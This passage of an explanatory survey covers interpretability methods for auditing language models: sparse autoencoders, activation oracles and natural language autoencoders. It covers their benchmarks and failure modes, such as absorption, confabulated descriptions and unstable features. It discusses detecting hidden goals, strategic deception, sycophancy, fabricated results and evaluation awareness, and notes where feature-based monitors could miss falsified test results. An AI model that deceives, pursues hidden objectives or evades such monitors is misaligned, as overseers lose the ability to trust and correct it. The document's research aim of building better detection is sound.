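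The combined feature helps only if the two concepts often appear in roughly the same ratio. For the activation (4, 3), the combined feature alone fits best at a strength of 4.8, which gives (2.88, 3.84) and a squared error of 1.96. The dictionary therefore depends on the texts the researchers chose as well as on the model. *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper from Google (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists as an open problem whether SAEs on language models learn spurious combinations, as they do in toy models. If they do, an auditor who searches for one of the two concepts may find no feature for it, even though the model represents it.

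### What TopK and JumpReLU change

The L1 penalty also makes every strength too small. If λ = 1 and only the combined feature is in use, at strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 4.5. The SAE then rebuilds (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4).

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. In the toy case with k = 1, it can use the full strength of 5. Researchers can also choose the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting λ until they get the number they want.

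TopK's drawback is that it gives every token k features, however much or little the token's activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version that shares one budget of features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. With an average of 32 active features per token, it rebuilt activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did. A poor choice of k can also greatly reduce the share of features that TopK finds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

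JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, starts from a different weakness. An ordinary encoder has to decide whether a feature is active and how strong it is with the same few parameters. Suppose its score, before ReLU, is 5 when a concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.4 through as a false positive. Lowering the offset by 0.5 removes the false positive but also cuts the 5 to 4.5. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

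JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 0.5, the two scores become 5 and 0. The L1 penalty would still shrink the 5, so the team replaced it with an L0 penalty, which counts active features and ignores their strengths. This makes θ hard to train, because a tiny change in it usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives the training algorithm no signal for adjusting it. The team therefore used scores close to θ to estimate the effect of changing it.

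On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and people and language models found the two methods' features about equally easy to interpret. McDougall and colleagues also chose JumpReLU, partly because it lets them penalise features that are active too often. They could eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

None of these changes removes the incentive to merge concepts. In the toy case, the L0 penalty is 2 for the separate features and 1 for the combined one, and a TopK encoder with k = 1 can represent both concepts only by using the combined feature.

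### From small models to open suites

The first SAEs for language models were trained on models far too weak to matter for safety testing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small Pythia models, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers. In an automated test, the SAE features were more interpretable than single dimensions of the activation or the directions that standard statistical methods find, though the advantage shrank in later layers. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues reported training dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a model with one layer and 512 neurons.

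It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic product, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. The team warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent lies without tending to tell them.

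Larger dictionaries also had a higher share of dead features, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of features were dead. Gao and colleagues cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 by changing how the SAE was initialized and adding a loss term that reactivates dead features. Still, when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations instead of its own, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth as much computation.

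Since then, several groups have published dictionaries for open models, so other researchers don't have to train their own. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) traces these releases from Gemma Scope in 2024 through similar suites for Llama and Qwen models, and adds SAEs for three Qwen3 chat models. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which use sparse features to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so they describe a step of computation instead of a state. Outsiders can't train SAEs for closed models such as Claude, because training requires access to the model's activations.

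McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about designing new kinds of SAE than about using SAEs on real tasks, such as debugging strange model behaviour. One use they propose is checking whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal.

### How features get their labels

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions with no names. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, pick out the passages where the feature activates most strongly, and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common.

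Cunningham and colleagues then scored each label by giving a language model only the label and asking it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Scores varied widely among their first five labels. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means it did not help predict the feature's response.

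Predicting a strength for every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use two simpler tests, which *Group-SAE* (2024) describes. In detection, a language model is given the label and several passages, and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the feature responds to those words. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with a label about the tight end, a position in American football. The marking is right if it falls on "tight end" in a sentence about a player, and wrong if it falls on "about" in a sentence about coaches. A label can pass detection but fail fuzzing if it describes the passage's topic and the feature responds only to particular words.

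A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because the scoring method gave too little weight to the uses of "stop" that did not activate the feature. They add that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. The error could matter a great deal to an auditor, since a feature labelled "deception" might respond only to deception in crime novels.

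Labels are also less reliable when a feature is only weakly active. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those on which the feature was active. That share was 98% when the feature's strength was above 5, but only 25% when it was barely active. Since researchers usually write labels from the strongest examples, an auditor who finds a worrying feature at low strength should check other passages where it is equally weak before trusting the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating every label as a hypothesis and testing it on new passages, including ones that almost fit the label.

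### What an auditor can do with features

An auditor who already suspects something can search the feature labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, offers such a search on its *Gemma-3-27B* page, which covers the largest model in Gemma Scope 2. The auditor can also start from an example of the behaviour. To find features for refusal, He and colleagues took a request for help with hacking and a reply that began with an apology, then looked for features that were strongly active on many of the reply's tokens. This method doesn't depend on the labels, but it can also pick up features for apologies or hacking, so the auditor needs contrasting examples.

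Someone without a specific suspicion can start from a transcript and list the features that are active on it. Anthropic's interpretability team says it typically finds transcripts with concerning behaviour, identifies important features in them, and then uses those features to monitor other transcripts. Some of these features indicate general tendencies, such as distress or evaluation awareness.

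A third use is to compare two checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training. An auditor could run the same transcripts through both versions and look for features that became more active. This works only if feature 500 means the same thing in both SAEs, but SAEs trained separately don't number their features the same way. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained each SAE on the base model first, then continued training a copy of it on the chat model's activations. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most features carry over. An auditor should probably start with the few that don't. A crosscoder can also avoid the numbering problem, because it is an SAE that rebuilds several sets of activations from one shared list of features and can cover both models at once.

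Finally, the auditor can change a feature's strength and see how the output changes:

h′ = h + (new strength − f(i)) · d(i)

Setting the new strength to zero ablates the feature, and setting it high steers the model towards it. This formula preserves the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A cruder method replaces the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, which changes the activation even if the auditor edits no features. In the toy case with the L1 penalty, (3, 4) would become (2.7, 3.6). Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the result would then mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error.

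When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. When they held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, the output changed in a way that fitted their interpretation. In another study, He and colleagues used their refusal features to push Qwen3 chat models towards refusing requests. But they counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, so an apology followed by compliance would also have counted.

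### Averaging over a whole turn

Listing the features on a transcript quickly becomes unmanageable. With 128 active features per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens produces 128,000 feature activations, and many of them concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, proposed averaging the activations over a whole turn, which is one message from the user or the assistant:

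h̄ = (h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the turn. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token and keeps properties that persist, such as topic or tone. An otherwise ordinary SAE is then trained on these averages and represents each turn with about 128 features, regardless of its length. It needs this separate training because an ordinary SAE failed to account for 35.5% of the averages' squared size, compared with 9.7% for one trained on them.

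The team trained theirs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 1.6 million turns from a public collection of chats. In one held-out chat, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE showed features for digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged one also showed a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". An auditor would want to know about that feature, since nothing in the answer indicates doubt. But the researchers chose the example by hand, and the answer came from a chat log that Qwen was only reading. It is still unknown whether such a feature would activate while a model was making its own mistake.

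A broader test used 2,000 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given a list of features and ten turns, the judge picked the turn that matched the list 95.0% of the time with ordinary features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. Ordinary features often refer to specific words, which makes a turn easy to recognise. When asked which list described a turn's characteristics more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged list in 79.7% of comparisons. Such judgements are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so Der and colleagues also computed the similarity between the feature labels and a summary of each turn. Turn-averaged features again scored highest. The method also identified the main topics of documents about 150 times longer than its average training example.

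Fewer features also make it easier to trace causes. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each feature influences later features and the output. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 candidate nodes with turn-averaged features and 128,000 with ordinary ones. The researchers built a graph for a 14-turn chat in which the assistant first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the repetition to a feature for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules), and then to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary features, they traced it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". However, when the team checked the estimated influences by intervening on the model, the estimates were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones.

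Averaging also hides brief events. A feature with strength 10 on two tokens of a 1,000-token answer adds about 0.02 to the average. If a model represents a secret only briefly, when a question touches on it, a turn-averaged SAE will probably miss it. A persistent tendency, such as flattering the user throughout an answer, should be much easier to detect.

Der and colleagues tried to combine the two in a nested SAE, which reserves half of its dictionary for turn averages and uses the whole dictionary for single tokens. It rebuilt both almost as well as the specialised versions did, but the judge found its feature lists less complete than either version's.

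## Tools that describe an activation in sentences

Lenses and sparse autoencoders output only items from a fixed list of tokens or features, and the reader has to work out how those items are related. A sentence can state the relation directly, for example that the model expects a grader to reward a biased answer. Two newer kinds of tool produce such sentences. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe it without a question. Both can also produce fluent but false sentences, which are harder to spot than a nonsense token in a list.

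### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA, a 2024 method for training models to answer questions about activations. Earlier versions handled narrow topics, such as a model's beliefs about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted an oracle that could answer questions unlike those in its training.

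Researchers first run the target, the model they want to study, on some text and save its activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder:

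h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so v doesn't dominate the sum. The remaining layers then process the sum like any other activation. The oracle starts with the same weights as the target, which presumably helps because the two already use similar directions for the same concepts.

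The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle received activations from a chat in which the assistant had special instructions, and had to answer questions about those instructions. For example, the answer to a question about the assistant's tone might be "Formal and professional". The second kind were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. Adding more kinds of example generally improved the oracle, even on fine-tuned versions of the target that were not used in its training.

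Each of these examples needs an answer that researchers already know, such as the instructions they gave an assistant. Researchers don't have known answers about what a model privately intends, so an oracle that answers a question about hidden motives is extrapolating from questions about tone and film reviews. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls this the core limitation of supervised methods.

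Training on questions with known answers can also teach an oracle to guess when the activations don't contain the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that many LatentQA questions asked about details of a long prompt that the activations might no longer contain. To replace these questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change and three smaller ones raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

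Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the original oracles on safety-related tasks in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, and the oracles did poorly. In one test, about half of the answers were too vague to be wrong, such as a claim that the model was uncertain about its calculations. The oracles often made up the more specific answers. For example, while the target model worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle reported that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

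Even when the oracle answers correctly, it may only have recovered the nearby text from the activation and reasoned from that, which researchers call text inversion. To test for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave the target complete problems and versions with a key fact missing, then took activations from identical words in both. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave both versions the same verdict on whether information was missing. The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, it did at least as well without the activations as with them.

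Bauer and colleagues attribute part of this poor record to the oracles' tendency to answer "No". On a test for sycophancy, one of the original oracles had an accuracy of 50%, but its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a sycophantic case scores higher than a non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance. However, Jakkli and colleagues also measured sycophancy detection by AUC and found 0.60 at best, so the tendency to answer "No" probably isn't the whole explanation.

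A simple precaution is to ask the same question several times. In a test where the oracle had to name a secret word, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained.

### Training without an answer key

NLAs avoid the need for known answers by using the activation itself as the check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to produce the original numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

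loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the description, would score zero.

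Training can't start this way with two untrained copies, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. In practice, the replies are summaries of the text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the summary. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

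Reinforcement learning then improves the score. The training algorithm can't trace the reconstruction error back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty on KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer keeps the descriptions close to ordinary English. NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

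An NLA is given no question, so its input doesn't hint at what the researcher suspects. Asking an oracle whether the target thinks a user is Russian suggests an answer, so an NLA description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that AI agents with an NLA did better in a blind audit.

NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging activations over a window and describing the average. This made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated a result, as long as the window was no longer than the fabricated passage. It also made it harder to recover a secret word that was prominent at only one position.

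### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

It seems reasonable to expect training to remove false claims, because they take up space and could mislead the reconstructor. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that training does remove useless text. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, and reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run.

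Their next experiment shows that false text can still be useful for reconstructing activations. They asked Claude to write false summaries related to the passage, and used these for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, a judge model rated 99.3% of this NLA's claims implausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start. Most of the normal NLA's claims were implausible too. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while its reconstructions improved.

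The score may depend on only a small part of each description. Even when Claude was told to make everything up, it usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and the NLA learned to do the same. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, it still scored 0.67. False claims may also be informative if they vary with the topic. For example, if the verbalizer always named a Korean king when the passage was about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to infer the topic from the name, even if the king was always the wrong one.

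In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a publicly released Qwen NLA. Of the 1,517 claims tested, only about 2% detectably affected the reconstruction when changed. The true share may be higher, since the test often misses information known to be there. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the gist of the description.

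Worse, the verbalizer and reconstructor may develop a private code in which false wording reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs of small artificial models. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded wording, which is consistent with the code being specific to the original pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so a code that depends on exact wording is unlikely. However, these tests could miss a consistently wrong name, because it would survive translation.

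In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), better reconstruction went along with more false or unsupported claims in the descriptions for all three open models tested. The descriptions were still informative enough that a separate model, given only the description, could usually pick the true continuation of the text from ten options.

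Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down is informative, but left and right still average to zero, so the expected error of the best guess doesn't improve. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the copy is ambiguous between right and up, a description that rules out up makes the noise easier to remove, so the verbalizer is rewarded for including that information.

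| Model | Claims unsupported or false: standard NLA | Claims unsupported or false: Flow-NLA | Continuation identified: standard NLA | Continuation identified: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

This is a real improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. The standard is strict, since a claim counts as unsupported if the source text neither states nor implies it.

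### Wrong in the details, usually right about the theme

Researchers call these false claims confabulations, and they tend to get the general subject right but the details wrong. One source text in Lek and colleagues' study says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it produced were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

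Zhang and Turner report that claims from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of a text, 28% when they named an entity and 24% when they gave a detail. Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the name of a real set of records that the passage didn't mention.

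One likely reason is that the details are often missing from the activation. Dingeto found that a probe on the Qwen model was about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general gist. The verbalizer still has to write several specific-sounding sentences, so it guesses the missing details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLA output for its themes and give more weight to claims that recur across adjacent tokens. When they tested this rule on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. Deleting a claim to see whether the reconstruction gets worse also helps a little. Deleting true claims made it worse by a larger amount on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

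The researchers could test both checks only on claims about the input text, because anyone can compare those with the text itself. Nobody knows whether repetition is as good a sign of accuracy for claims about what the model believes or intends. Adjacent activations are similar, so the verbalizer could easily make the same error on several of them.

Bazzani and Mossing made an NLA's claims substantially more accurate by adding a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's thinking.

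### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more basic than invented details, because the score does not depend on whether an explanation is true. They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies an activation by its response to apologetic words such as "sorry". The second explains the activation as the model choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the reconstructed vector.

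Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLAs as a way to generate hypotheses. They don't treat reconstruction as proof, and they back up each case study with another method. They also found causal evidence by editing descriptions. They converted the original and edited versions to activations and added the difference to the model's activations, which could change a rhyme the model was planning. In another test, a prompt rewarded even numbers, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of it made the model choose odd numbers more often.

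Šekrst and Geld accept these results but draw a narrower conclusion. They argue that the edits show the words pick out a state that affects the output, but not that this state is a belief about rewards, since a representation of the task instructions could have the same effect. Similarly, they argue that an NLA used to study evaluation awareness may detect something that differs between tests and real use, but this could be the artificiality of the prompt. They add that checking a hypothesis by other means is hardest for hidden objectives and strategic deception, where there is no known answer to check against in a production model.

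Experiments by Bazzani and Mossing give each side some support. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a writer's native language, or the period of a book, from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. So the descriptions contain information missing from the model's direct answers. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, better training wouldn't enable the verbalizer to explain what caused an answer.

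Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score measures, and the NLA with the false warm start comes close to demonstrating it. Each explanation therefore needs its own test, though this doesn't mean that the explanations are usually wrong. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts separately and using the reconstructor to check the explanatory part. A researcher would edit the explanatory clause and compare the activations reconstructed from the original and edited versions. If they are the same, the score gives the clause no support. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. But the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond to it much as it would to a new instruction, whether or not the original clause was true.

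## Do the features match what the model computes? Benchmarks and sanity checks of sparse autoencoders

A feature can have a convincing label without corresponding to anything the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make four claims: that the dictionary recovers the real components of an activation, that a label describes its feature accurately, that the model's computation relies on the feature, and that the feature helps with some task. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, a feature may steer a model reliably even if the accepted explanation of how it does so is wrong.

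### What the reconstruction leaves out

One test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. Many papers turn it into a percentage by comparing the SAE with a crude alternative that sets all the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(SAE)) / (L(zero) − L(original))

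Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 with the SAE and 12 with zeros. The SAE then recovers 9.7 / 10, or 97%, of the loss. The score is high mainly because the zeros raise the loss so much.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage in training compute instead. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The GPT-4 figure that Gao and colleagues published, about a tenth, is at the mild end of this range. Bushnaq argues that the same increase in loss matters more for a better model, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE could therefore miss half of a model's concepts, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. In a reply, Leo Gao agreed that the usual percentages are misleadingly large.

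An auditor who only reads features does not damage the model. But the features leave out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and nobody knows in advance whether the missing information matters.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues found in a small dictionary a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, including one for the digits and one for encoded text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So the concepts an auditor finds depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

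Absorption is worse for an auditor, because a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. In one SAE, a feature that was active on most words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a feature for the word "short" activated in its place.

A toy case shows why training encourages this. Suppose the first number in an activation means "starts with S" and the second means "is the word 'short'". The activation is (1, 0) on other words beginning with S and (1, 1) on "short". An SAE can rebuild (1, 1) exactly in two ways:

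| Features active on "short" | Strengths | L1 penalty | Number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for S and (0, 1) for "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) for "short", with the S included | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The second way gets a smaller penalty whether the penalty adds up the features' strengths or counts the active features. It doesn't affect other words, where the S feature works normally. The model still represents the S in "short", but anyone who reads only the S feature will conclude that it doesn't.

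Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't solve it. The S feature would pass most tests of its label, since it classifies nearly every word correctly. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" could activate on lies in general but not on falsified test results, because a more specific feature activates on those instead. A monitor built on the general feature would then miss the case that matters most to a developer. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that information can be present even when the feature for it is inactive.

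### Different seeds and random networks

If SAEs find the model's own components, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

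*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) reports more consistent features, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different TopK runs, where 1 means identical. This is an average over all features, whereas the earlier figure is a share of features, so they measure different things. A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, because a dictionary has room for only some of a model's concepts. But an auditor with a single SAE can't tell which of its features another run would have found.

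A feature could also recur in every run because of a pattern in the text, whatever the model does with it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the automated scores for the feature labels were similar to those for trained models. A random network still carries the identity of each token forward, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday", and a language model can easily label it. A high average label score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though the features of trained models may still be meaningful.

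In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the real model and randomised parts of the SAE instead, such as the feature directions. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on classification with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's answers. On artificial activations built from known components, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the components.

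An SAE can look good or bad on artificial data, depending on how well its settings match that data. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, in which a method designed around how often features occur recovered all of them when its assumptions covered the true range of frequencies, but only 3.9% when they didn't. The true range is unknown for real language models.

Editing a feature can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that feature, so the editing scores in the study by Korznikov and colleagues are less surprising than they may seem. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an example from Makelov and colleagues. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks a concept but later layers ignore it, while the second is normally zero but would affect the answer if it weren't. An investigator takes two prompts, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 0), and copies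 the part of their difference that lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71) into the second prompt's activation, which becomes (0.5, 0.5). The answer changes because the second number is no longer zero, although the model doesn't normally use that number to produce its answer.

### What a benchmark of SAEs can measure

For some time, researchers compared new SAE designs mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity. SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025, added tests closer to what people want SAEs for. It has eight metrics and came with more than 200 SAEs of different designs. One metric measures absorption, and another checks whether changing a few features can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. A third tests whether removing features makes a model lose dangerous knowledge without losing much else.

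Better scores for reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably bring better results on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, were the clearest example. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so it needs general features that also cover "short" instead of leaving that word to a more specialized feature. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the older measures but much better at separating concepts, and their lead grew with the size of the dictionary.

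Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that benchmarks usually weight every feature equally, even though a few contribute far more than the rest. In SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. They found that the features contributing most were less interpretable than others and more often near-duplicates of each other. An SAE can therefore score well on average even if the features that contribute most to most transcripts are among its worst.

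Making SAEs sparser tends to increase this imbalance. On GPT-2 Small, the imbalance grew in 17 of 18 combinations of SAE design and dictionary size. Zhang and Wang leave open whether greater sparsity separates concepts or mostly suppresses weaker features.

They also point out a problem with using random samples to test labels for rare features. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. A label that mentions only Socrates would then pass, because the sample has no Los Angeles example to show that the label is incomplete.

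### The comparison with plain probes

SAE features might be good detectors even if they don't match what the model computes. A fair test compares them with an ordinary probe. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a test, on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team also used test prompts that differed from the training examples, such as jailbreaks, because a monitor will receive requests that its developers didn't foresee.

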